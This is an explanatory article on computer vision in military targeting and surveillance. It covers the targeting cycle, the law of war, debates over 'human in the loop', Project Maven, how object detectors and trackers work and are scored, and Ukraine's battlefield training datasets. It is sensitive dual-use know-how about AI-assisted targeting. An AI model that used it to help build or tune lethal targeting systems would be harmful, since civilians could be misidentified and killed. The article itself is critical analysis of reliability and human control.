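# Computer vision in military targeting and surveillance, and what it means for human control

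## What targeting is and how machines came to read images

Computer vision is software that extracts information from images or video. It finds objects, labels them and follows them from one frame to the next. Armed forces use it to search drone and satellite imagery, to show commanders possible targets, and to steer some weapons in the last stretch of flight. Part of this has an older military name, automatic target recognition, which covers software that detects and labels possible targets in data from sensors such as cameras, radars and heat imagers. Images supply much of the evidence on which officers decide to kill people. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of that decision still belongs to a person when software examines the images.

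Targeting involves more than shooting. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, though the response need not be a bomb. Planners do most of this work through deliberate targeting, usually three or four days before a mission. Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late to include in the plan, and staff may have to finish it in minutes.

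Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The wording dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. His phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted in *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Officers call the sequence the kill chain, though "targeting cycle" is a more neutral name.

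### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a drone is circling a valley where intelligence staff expect enemy missile units. A long truck with something cylindrical on its bed pulls off the road beside a row of trees.

Before software was used in the find step, spotting the truck depended on an analyst watching the video. The analyst looked for some things more than others. Air Force doctrine requires commanders to anticipate what their sensors may pick up and not to ask for unfocused detection, so somebody had put launchers on the list before the truck appeared. The find step produces only a possible target that deserves a closer look.

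In the fix step, the crew zooms in on the truck or the command post borrows a second sensor, and staff try to establish what the object is and exactly where it is. Positive identification belongs to this step, and can rest on a person recognising the shape, on radio emissions or on friend-or-foe transponders. Italy attached a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) saying that staff may leave positive identification until the mission is under way only in dynamic targeting, and that they must then obtain it in the fix step.

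Then somebody has to keep watching. If the truck drives under the trees and the crew loses it, they may have to redo the fix and possibly the find, because the next long truck to come out could be a different one. Staff can also track a vehicle backwards by replaying recorded video to see where it came from, which the US Air Force found especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The fourth step is also called "target". Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when a force may shoot). They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, pick a weapon and ask the responsible officer for approval. This can be the longest of the six steps, and it also involves images, because someone has to notice nearby buildings, such as a house across the road.

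In the engage step, staff confirm again that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, traditionally a pilot or drone crew who can see the launcher on a screen. To assess the strike, an analyst uses new imagery to judge whether the launcher is out of action and may recommend a second attack.

A person traditionally looked at a picture in every step, to answer a different question each time. The steps also overlap. When the drone that spots the truck carries its own missiles, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and approval and attack may follow without lengthy coordination. The Air Force acknowledges that staff who are rushed give less thought to details such as fuse settings or the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of harm to bystanders and friendly troops.

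### What a picture can settle

The sentence "that is an enemy launcher and we can hit it" contains four claims: something is there (detection), it is a truck carrying a launcher and not a crane (classification), it is a specific model belonging to a specific side (identification), and a commander may lawfully attack it. The first three are vision tasks, which software can at least attempt from the image. The legal judgement is not a vision task, because it depends mostly on information the camera doesn't capture.

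Even the vision tasks get much harder as the identification required gets more specific. Shelby Pierson, who formerly directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that interprets overhead imagery, wants the military to adopt computer vision faster. But in *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) concedes that "tank or truck" is often enough for an intelligence analyst, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, its close descendant. That takes finely labelled example images, which are difficult to collect and become outdated when the enemy modifies its equipment or sets out decoys. Ownership can be even harder to determine. Russia and Ukraine both fight with Soviet-designed tanks, so a viewer may be certain of the model and still not know whose it is.

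The Air Force also asks staff to identify intent, which a single frame rarely shows. Combat identification starts with friend, foe or neutral, then covers the type of platform and, "when possible", intent, which staff might infer from the way a vehicle moves relative to their own troops. The same doctrine separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors pick up, from its functional ones: what it does, whether it works and how much the enemy depends on it. Functional characteristics are mostly not directly observable, and reaching a conclusion about them can take a good deal of speculation. The label "launcher" on a screen is based on an object's appearance, but a viewer can very easily take it as evidence of the object's function.

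The law of armed conflict imposes three duties on whoever plans or decides on an attack. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts much of what these duties require as binding customary law.

- Distinction: attackers must at all times distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
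- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack on a lawful target if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

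A working enemy launcher is a military objective almost anywhere it stands. If it is parked beside a clinic, the commander has to weigh the risk to patients against the military advantage of destroying it that day, and may have to wait until it moves. The drone's camera shows the clinic's roof but may not show how many people are inside. It cannot show the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and on how the launcher was about to be used.

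People are harder to identify as targets than launchers are. Parsa, in *Targeting in International Law*, points out that distinction long relied on uniforms, which showed that their wearers were open to attack, and that insurgents wear civilian clothes precisely to deny their enemies that sign. He recounts a US drone strike in Yemen in January 2013 that killed Ali al-Qawli, a teacher who also worked as a driver, along with his cousin and a passenger who was allegedly the bodyguard of an alleged al-Qaeda member. Yemen's interior ministry later cleared al-Qawli and his cousin of any connection to the passenger. A detector could have labelled the car and its occupants perfectly without helping anyone decide whether they were lawful targets. Parsa also makes the much stronger argument that categories such as "legitimate target" come from ways of seeing and knowing, and not from legal norms, but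 the practical problem doesn't depend on that argument.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually classifies weapons by the human's position relative to "the loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. The standard definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch added that an on-the-loop weapon is effectively out of the loop if the supervision is limited enough, a caveat people tend to omit when they use these definitions.

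Government terms do not match these labels exactly. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compared the labels with the US defence department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes both out-of-the-loop weapons and weapons with a human supervisor, so two people can agree on how a weapon works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

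DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, has since argued in *The End of the Loop* for dropping the "loop" labels altogether. His first example is adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance, even though the car is the same. His military example is C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do it that some observers would put the operator outside the loop.

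DiNapoli's more damaging point is that the labels set no minimum for what the person does. A person counts as in the loop whether they understand the evidence and can change the outcome or just press a button whenever a light comes on. He also notes that the term appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, though it is popular with officials. In 2021 a colonel told reporters that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief doubted that a human could always be in the loop for every autonomous decision. It is unclear whether the two disagreed, because they may have had different decisions in mind.

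In the example of the truck by the trees, software draws a box around the truck, an analyst accepts the box, and an officer approves the strike. Most people would call that a human in the loop. The label applies whether the officer watched the truck for twenty minutes and asked about the clinic or had only a few seconds and a cropped still. It also doesn't account for the vehicles that the software never boxed, which perhaps nobody looked at.

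DiNapoli wants to replace "the loop" with "meaningful human control", the contested standard for how much a person must know, decide and be able to stop when force is used. The new phrase could be just as vague unless it is tied to particular tasks. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) offers more useful advice here, which is to centre any analysis of human control on actual military targeting practice. Much of what people did in targeting was look at pictures.

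### From photo interpreters to Project Maven

For most of the Cold War, skilled interpreters read overhead imagery by eye. Interpreters at the US National Photographic Interpretation Center found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 by studying aerial photographs. According to Pierson, the center was already exploring early computer methods in that era because it had more satellite film than its analysts could handle.

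Automatic target recognition made some progress in the 1980s and 1990s, but the software was brittle. Engineers generally chose in advance the features that identified a vehicle, such as an outline or a pattern of hot spots, and the program searched for them. This could work on the test range, but performance dropped when the weather, lighting or background changed. Pierson thinks the experience strengthened analysts' belief that only people could reliably interpret a complicated scene, and that belief was reasonable given the evidence of those decades.

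Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, changed this. People label a large number of images, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write down what a truck looks like. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. A picture counted as an error if the right label was missing from the program's five best guesses. Their network erred on about 15 per cent of the pictures and the runner-up on about 26 per cent, a very large gap for such a contest, and the field switched to neural networks within a few years. But the contest used ordinary photographs from the internet. Recognising a vehicle a few dozen pixels long, seen from above through haze, is a different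 problem, and armed forces would need their own labelled images.

By 2017 US drones had recorded millions of hours of video, and Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) described the volume as overwhelming the people who had to watch it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told an industry conference that hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, as Trajectory Magazine reported in *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

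Shanahan ran the Pentagon's response, Project Maven. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, created it on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first job was to process drone video from the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to organise the labelling of data, find the computing power, and fit the resulting software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Work asked for computer vision for "object detection, classification, and alerts", but did not ask for software to decide whose vehicle had been detected or whether to strike it.

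Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that summer in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017) that the software would start with 38 classes of object, so people had decided what it could report before it processed any live video. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The team had begun with six members. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon reported that the team's software was in use against ISIS and that the intelligence staff who used it praised it highly.

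## How software detects an object in an image

The core of Project Maven's software was a set of detectors, which are trained models that take in an image and return a box, a label and a score for each object they find. Armed forces rarely publish the designs of their detectors, but companies and universities document theirs in detail, and most of those use much the same steps to get from image to box.

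### From pixels to a box

One frame from the drone above the valley shows the long truck beside the trees. If the frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, the software receives about 6.2 million numbers. Many detectors work on smaller images, often 640 by 640 pixels, so the software either shrinks the frame or cuts it into tiles. Shrinking is quicker, but it reduces a truck 60 pixels long to 20 pixels.

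The network then computes features, which are numbers that record where patterns occur. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of numbers, usually three by three, across the image. At every position it multiplies each number in the grid by the value beneath it and adds up the results, which gives a high number wherever the local pattern resembles the grid. Early layers typically pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those into larger patterns such as a row of wheels. Training sets the numbers in the grids, so the network may come to rely on something that appeared alongside trucks in its training images, such as a road.

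The network proposes boxes from these features. YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of convolutional detectors that do this in a single pass, whereas some older designs first picked out promising regions and then classified each one. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Ultralytics released most recently. In a 640-pixel image, it can evaluate 8,400 positions, the total from three grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide (6,400 + 1,600 + 400). For each position, the network produces four numbers that place a box and one score for each class of object. With the 38 classes that Maven started with, that would come to about 353,000 numbers per frame, nearly all describing empty ground.

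The class scores start as raw numbers of any size. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts each raw number z into a confidence score between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The formula doesn't guarantee that a box with a score of 0.88 has an 88% chance of being right. To check, testers have to collect all the boxes that scored about 0.88 and count how many are right. If only 70 in 100 are, the detector is overconfident. A close match between score and accuracy applies only to images like the ones in the test.

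Several neighbouring positions will usually put a box around the same truck, so the program has to recognise duplicates. It measures how far two boxes coincide with a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the boxes cover

Suppose two boxes are each 20 units long and 10 high, and one is shifted 5 units lengthwise from the other. Each has an area of 200. They overlap in a 15-by-10 strip with an area of 150, and together they cover 200 + 200 − 150 = 250. The intersection over union (IoU) is 150 / 250 = 0.6.

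Non-maximum suppression, the usual clean-up step, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A limit of 0.5 would remove one of the two boxes above, but a limit of 0.7 would leave both, and the analyst would see two trucks marked where there is one.

The program can also make the opposite mistake and delete a real truck as a duplicate. This can happen when trucks park close together at an angle to the camera, because the upright boxes around them overlap heavily. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) states more generally that this clean-up adds delay and can give unstable results in crowded scenes, which are common in overhead imagery. One remedy is to let the boxes rotate so that they fit the vehicles more tightly. Another is to train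 the network to produce only one box per object. YOLO26 does this by default and in that mode returns at most 300 boxes per image, which is more than enough for a valley but may be too few for a large vehicle depot.

Finally, the program discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold and draws the rest. If the threshold is 0.5, the analyst sees a box marked "truck, 0.88" but not the box the software computed for a half-hidden shape under the trees, which scored 0.3.

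### Misses and false alarms

To grade a detector, testers run it on images in which people have already marked every object. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the human's box by some minimum, often an IoU of 0.5. Two ratios then describe the result:

- Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- Recall = correct detections ÷ all objects really present

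Say a set of test images contains four trucks and the detector returns seven boxes. Their scores are 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong), 0.60 (correct), 0.40 (wrong), 0.30 (wrong) and 0.20 (correct). Only the threshold changes between the rows below.

| Threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
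| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

No row is best for every purpose. An analyst searching a valley for launchers might accept three false alarms to avoid missing one launcher, since a second look can dismiss them. For a weapon that steers towards whatever the software has boxed, a false alarm could kill someone. The choice of row changes what everyone later in the targeting cycle sees. Pierson writes that US intelligence and defence organisations have only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. Two units with identical software could therefore get quite different detections.

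Researchers who compare models want a number that doesn't depend on the threshold. Average precision (AP) provides one. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, which traces a curve, and AP is the area under it:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1, where p(r) is the precision at that recall

For a short list, AP can be calculated by averaging the precision at each point where the detector finds another real object, counting zero for each object it never finds. In the example, this gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, or about 0.83. Benchmarks then average over all classes. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so poorly fitted boxes lower a model's score as well as wrong ones. AP is useful for choosing between models, but it is a poor guide to how many of the boxes on a particular screen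 are right, because that depends on the threshold in use and on how often real targets appear in the images.

### Convolutional and transformer detectors

The main alternative to the convolutional design is the transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots. A detection transformer divides the image, or features computed from it, into patches and calculates how much each patch should contribute to interpreting the others, an operation called attention. A convolution works on a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of the image. Attention can connect them in one step, which might help the software detect a truck when a tree hides its middle.

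Transformers also don't need a clean-up step to remove duplicates. The network has a fixed number of slots, each of which outputs one object or nothing. During training, the program pairs each real object with exactly one slot and penalises any other slot that outputs the same object.

Comparing every patch with every other takes a lot of computation. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. Newer transformers reduce the computation by sampling only a few points, but Jocher and colleagues argue that such custom operations, together with large pretrained components and fixed image sizes, make these models harder to run on varied small processors. Their company makes the competing design, so this is partly a sales argument, but it matters for a drone that carries its own computer.

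The best models of each kind are almost equally accurate. A separate analysis, *YOLO26* (2026), gives the largest YOLO26 model, with 55.7 million adjustable numbers, an AP of 56.3 per cent on COCO. It gives a leading transformer, DEIM-D-FINE-X, with 61.7 million, an AP of 56.5 per cent. Ultralytics' own paper reports up to 57.5 per cent for the YOLO26 family. The 1.2-point difference between the two papers' YOLO26 scores is larger than the 0.2-point gap between YOLO26 and DEIM-D-FINE-X. All these scores, like the ImageNet results, come from tests on ordinary photographs.

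Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Ultralytics reports that its models take between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, depending on the model's size. Video at 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame. A cheap processor on a drone will be slower, which is one reason the family includes small models, though they are much less accurate. The smallest has an AP of 40.9 per cent.

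Both designs give the officer a box, a label and a score, but no reason that the officer could check.

### Searching by description

An ordinary detector can report only the classes on its list. If the list lacks "launcher", the software may label a truck-mounted launcher as a truck or miss it. Image-and-text foundation models loosen this restriction. They are large models trained on broad data, mostly captioned pictures, that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a model converts each picture and phrase into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the model so that a picture's list is close to the list for a phrase that describes it.

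YOLOE-26, an extension of YOLO26, can search an image for objects that match a typed description. It converts the description into a list of numbers, multiplies it term by term with the list for each region of the image, and adds up the products to score how well that region matches. An analyst looking for launchers could type "truck carrying a long cylinder" without waiting for someone to label hundreds of examples. The user can also supply an example picture instead of a description, or have the model label whatever it finds using a built-in vocabulary.

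Pierson says that foundation models have already reduced the need for large, specially labelled datasets and help systems to generalise across sensors and environments, but cites an essay and a Pentagon strategy document rather than test results. The claim is plausible for broad categories, but there are reasons to expect a smaller saving in labelled data for target identification. Jocher and colleagues acknowledge that text prompts work badly for objects that are hard to describe concisely, such as unfamiliar industrial defects. A particular tank variant has a name, but captioned pictures from the internet probably include few that show it from directly above, under a net, in the rain. On LVIS, a benchmark with more than a thousand kinds of everyday object, the largest YOLOE-26 model reaches an AP of 40.6 per cent with text prompts. That score isn't directly comparable with the COCO scores,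 but it is consistent with many misses and false alarms.

These models can also need much more computing power. YOLOE-26 limits the computation by using a compact text component. The largest image-and-text models have billions of adjustable numbers and generally need data-centre processors, so a drone would have to send them its video over a link that the enemy may be jamming.

Detectors that accept free-text phrases are even harder to check. With 38 fixed classes, testers can measure precision and recall for each class before anyone relies on the software. With free text, there is no complete list to test. "Truck", "lorry" and "military vehicle" may return different boxes from the same frame, and an analyst may type a phrase that no tester tried. The model will also return scores for phrases that an image cannot confirm. Someone who types "enemy truck" may well get boxes with confidence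 scores, although the image contains no evidence of who owns the truck.

### How much ground one pixel covers

Software can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. The number of pixels across an object is its real size divided by the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 0.3 metres per pixel, which is about as sharp as commercial satellite imagery usually gets, a vehicle 7 metres long spans about 23 pixels, and a person 0.5 metres wide spans fewer than 2. So few pixels may suggest that someone is there, particularly if the person moves, but they can't show whether the person is carrying a rifle or a tool.

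A drone can capture more detail by flying lower or zooming in. At 5 centimetres per pixel, the same vehicle spans 140 pixels and the person 10. But each frame then covers less ground. A frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 576 metres at 30 centimetres per pixel and only 96 metres at 5. Crews therefore tend to search with a wide view and then zoom in, so the software often has to make its first detection when the object appears in the least detail.

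Small objects also cause problems in training. Under the standard method, a detector learns about an object from grid points that fall inside the box around it. Jocher and colleagues point out that a very small box can fall between the points, so the network learns nothing from that example. YOLO26 temporarily enlarges tiny boxes while it picks the points, which ensures that small objects count in training but doesn't add any pixels to them.

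The same position error also lowers the score more for small objects. If a detector places a 20-by-10-pixel box one pixel too far along the long side, the IoU is still about 0.9. For a person 2 pixels wide and 2 high, the same error leaves 2 shared pixels out of 6, an IoU of 0.33. If the test requires 0.5, the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

### Daylight, heat and radar

The camera's type matters as much as its sharpness. Armed forces mainly use three kinds of image, and each hides different things.

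| | What the image records | Where it is strong | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Reflected sunlight | Fine detail, colour and markings | Darkness, cloud, smoke, paint and nets |
| Thermal camera | Heat given off by surfaces | People and running engines, day or night | Backgrounds of similar temperature, insulating covers, cloud and heavy fog |
| Imaging radar | Echoes of the radar's own radio pulses | Metal objects, through cloud and darkness | Clutter from buildings, awkward viewing angles, radar reflectors used as decoys |

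After a truck has driven all morning, its engine and tyres glow against the grass in a thermal image. By the next dawn, the truck may have cooled to the temperature of the ground and become almost invisible to the camera. Radar would still get a strong echo from it, but the radar image would show a cluster of bright points on a grainy background. Most people cannot read such an image without training, and the cluster changes when the truck turns.

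A detector trained on daylight pictures learns patterns that may not exist in thermal or radar images, so developers normally need labelled examples from each sensor. Combining sensors helps because a plywood decoy that fools a daylight camera lacks the engine heat that a thermal camera would detect in a real vehicle. But the officer may be looking at a familiar colour picture while the software's score comes partly from a radar image that the officer can't interpret.

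### Labels and counter-examples

A training set for a detector consists of images in which somebody has drawn a box around each object and chosen its label from a list. Companies can hire almost anyone to label everyday objects. Labelling military images requires people who can recognise the equipment, and secrecy limits who may see the images. According to Pierson, US classification rules routinely keep developers from accessing the data they need to retrain their models.

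Software now does some of the labelling as well. Jocher and colleagues noticed that people had left many objects unmarked in the images used for YOLOE-26, though a trained detector could find them reliably, so they used software to add the missing labels. Training treats everything outside the boxes as background, so an unmarked truck trains the network to ignore trucks. But labels from a detector can pass its mistakes on to the next detector unless people check them.

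Negative examples are images of things that resemble the target but are something else. If the only vehicles with a cylinder on the bed in a training set are missile launchers, nothing in the training teaches the network to tell a launcher from a milk tanker. Developers need images of tankers, logging trucks, cranes and plenty of empty roadside, none of them labeled "launcher". Pierson writes that such examples often matter as much as the positive ones. They are also easy to neglect, because a military unit has little reason to collect and sort thousands of pictures of milk tankers.

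More precise labels require much more training data. A tank and a truck differ in outline, and the difference is still visible at 23 pixels. A T-72 and a T-90 have almost the same hull and differ mainly in the armour blocks and equipment on the turret, which may cover only a pixel or two at a resolution of 0.3 metres. The developer therefore needs sharper images and labellers who know the variants. The training images also have to show each variant from many angles, in different seasons, and when it is dirty, damaged or under nets. If all the T-90s in the training set are standing in snow, the network may learn to recognise the snow instead of the tank.

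### Ukraine's training sets

Ukraine's main collection of military training data, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share drone video and reports of enemy positions, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aircraft such as Shahed attack drones. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, published when Britain negotiated access to the data, says the material comes from daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

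The collection of 5 million frames is large, given that private companies could hardly gather such images themselves, but it is much smaller than some press accounts suggest. The New York Times described it as 5 million videos, according to a summary in Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). A frame is a single image, and 5 million consecutive frames at 30 a second would last about 46 hours. The ministry presumably picked the frames from far more footage, and a varied selection is more useful than consecutive frames that look nearly alike.

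The ministry didn't explain in its announcement who drew the boxes used as labels or how anyone checked them. Its list of targets includes infantry but no category for civilians, though the full set may well contain them. This matters because farmers and people fleeing a village are the negative examples that help a model learn who isn't infantry. The footage also comes from reconnaissance and strikes, so it probably over-represents vehicles that drone crews found and under-represents well-hidden ones.

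Published results are also limited. The ministry says that a detector trained on the set finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in live drone video. This figure is recall, reported without precision. A company that already uses the platform told the New York Times that its model's false positives were below 5 per cent during training. That could mean that fewer than 5 in 100 detections were wrong, or that fewer than 5 in 100 images without a target triggered a false alarm. These are very different measures, and either would describe performance in training rather than in combat.

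Developers can select labelled footage of, for example, tanks in winter or trucks at night, train a model on it, and load the model onto a drone. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, citing the same New York Times report, says a database category such as "tanks" can become an item on the drone operator's menu. Whoever decided which frames counted as tanks therefore helped decide what the drone will look for.

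Ukrainian companies can apply for access to the Avengers Labs platform if their owners and managers have no ties to Russia and the company owns no business there, is not under sanctions and does not operate in occupied territory. The published conditions cover loyalty and security but not the quality of a company's testing. By September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform and three resulting products were in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

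Other countries soon gained access. Ukraine had already promised German partners battlefield information from DELTA in April 2026, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Britain became the first foreign country to join Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed on 24 August. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for equipment that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The companies must also pass Ukrainian export controls. The data may be used in command posts as well as drones. A defence source confirmed to the military publisher Janes that Britain was considering it for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target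 identification*). Denmark joined on 18 November through its military AI centre (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, has a narrower purpose: it provides daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed drones, to companies that build interceptors. Soldiers collected the images, and the platform runs on software from the US company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrainian developers can get access after a security check, and more than 100 companies have done so, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. A Shahed against the sky is far easier to label than a person in a field because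 there are fewer non-targets to confuse it with, but the dataset still has to include birds, friendly drones and civilian aircraft.

Companies can use Avengers Labs for free, but they must give Ukraine's forces licences for the software they build with it. According to a New York Times report relayed by Slovo i Dilo, the licence agreements contain no separate human rights provisions, and Ukraine says the governments receiving access are responsible for compliance with the Geneva Conventions. In the same report, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warns that models trained on this war may perform worse in another one, where the weapons and vehicles are different.

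Ukraine also restricts what its partners can see. The ministry strips out identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Companies train their models inside a closed system and can neither download the frames nor view them directly. This is a sensible wartime precaution, but it limits outside checking. If a British company's model keeps mistaking tractors for howitzers, its engineers can't check the training images for mislabelled tractors and would have to rely on the ministry to do it.

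## Watching wide areas and following people

A detector processes each image separately. It can mark a truck in a valley today, but it has no record that the same spot was empty yesterday. Surveillance depends on comparing images over time, and Pierson names two methods she considers proven. Change detection finds changes from a known baseline across a wide area. Persistent object monitoring follows vehicles, ships or launchers from place to place.

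### Finding what has changed

Suppose a satellite photographs the valley on Monday and again on Tuesday. The software first aligns the two pictures so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It looks for landmarks that appear in both, such as road junctions, and stretches one picture until they coincide. Then it subtracts:

change at a pixel = | brightness on Tuesday − brightness on Monday |

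The result is close to zero where nothing has happened, and a truck that arrived overnight shows up as a bright patch.

Many things of no military interest also show up as changes between two satellite images. Snow, ploughing and tides alter whole landscapes. At 0.3 metres per pixel, an alignment error of two pixels produces a false band of change 60 centimetres wide along the edge of every roof. A building 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 17-metre shadow at 30 degrees, so an image taken later in the day, when the sun is lower, shows a 7-metre strip of change beside the building.

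The last step is therefore to filter out changes that don't matter. Developers can train a network on pairs of images in which people have marked the relevant changes. They can also run a detector on both images and compare the results, such as nine trucks on Monday and twelve on Tuesday. A strict filter will discard some real arrivals, and no filter can reveal the launcher if it was already under its net on Monday, because nothing changed between the images.

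### Linking detections into a track

Following a moving truck usually takes video. The detector returns a new set of boxes for every frame, and a second program, the tracker, has to match the boxes that belong to the same vehicle. Most trackers predict where each vehicle should be in the new frame and look for a detection nearby. Many still use the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, to combine these predictions with imperfect measurements.

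Say a truck is 100 metres along a road and a van is 7 metres ahead of it, both moving at 10 metres a second. Half a second later the truck should be at 105 metres and the van at 112. The detector returns boxes at 106 and 111. If the truck is the box at 106 and the van is the one at 111, each prediction was off by 1 metre, a total of 2. The reverse pairing gives a total of 12, so the tracker rejects it. It then corrects the truck's position, allowing for some error in both the prediction and the detection:

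new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1 and is higher when detections are more reliable than predictions. If K is 0.6, the new estimate is 105 + 0.6 × 1 = 105.6 metres. The tracker repeats this for every vehicle in every frame.

When the truck drives under trees, the tracker has no detection to correct its prediction. It keeps the track open for a set time and searches a growing area, because after 20 seconds the truck could be 200 metres further on if it kept its speed, or still near where it vanished if it stopped. With a short time limit, the tracker drops the truck and treats it as a new vehicle when it comes out, but a longer limit gives the tracker more chances to attach the old track to another vehicle.

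### When two tracks are swapped

Two similar trucks go under trees together. When they emerge, the tracker swaps their ID numbers. Every box is still in the right place and correctly labeled "truck", so the detector's precision and recall are perfect and the analyst sees nothing odd.

A common test score barely registers the mistake either. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) adds up the errors over all the frames of a video:

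MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) ÷ objects present

If each of the two trucks appears in 100 frames, there are 200 appearances to find. If the tracker swaps their identities halfway through, that counts as two switches, so the score is 1 − 2/200, or 0.99. Another measure, IDF1, reflects how consistently each track stays on one vehicle, and it is 0.5 for the same video because each track follows its original truck for only half the frames. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a score of 99 per cent even if an analyst using the tracker had ended up following the wrong truck.

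The risk also grows over a long journey. Suppose the tracker has a 2 per cent chance of a swap each time the truck passes close to a similar vehicle. After 30 such encounters, the chance of no swap is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent.

Suppose one truck left an ammunition store and the other a bakery. After the swap, the recorded track runs from the ammunition store to the baker's house. Neither truck made that journey, but the track looks unbroken to an analyst who replays it. To catch the error, the analyst would have to go back to the video at the trees, and would need some reason to look there.

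### From tracks to a pattern of life

A track ends when a vehicle leaves the camera's view. To find it again on another camera, the software uses re-identification. A network converts each picture of a vehicle or person into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same vehicle or person, and the program searches the other camera's detections for the closest match. With people, the software often just matches clothes and build, so it can fail when someone takes off a coat. With vehicles seen from above and no number plate visible, it may only find one of the same type and colour, such as another white pickup. Changes in light, angle or sensor make the lists less comparable.

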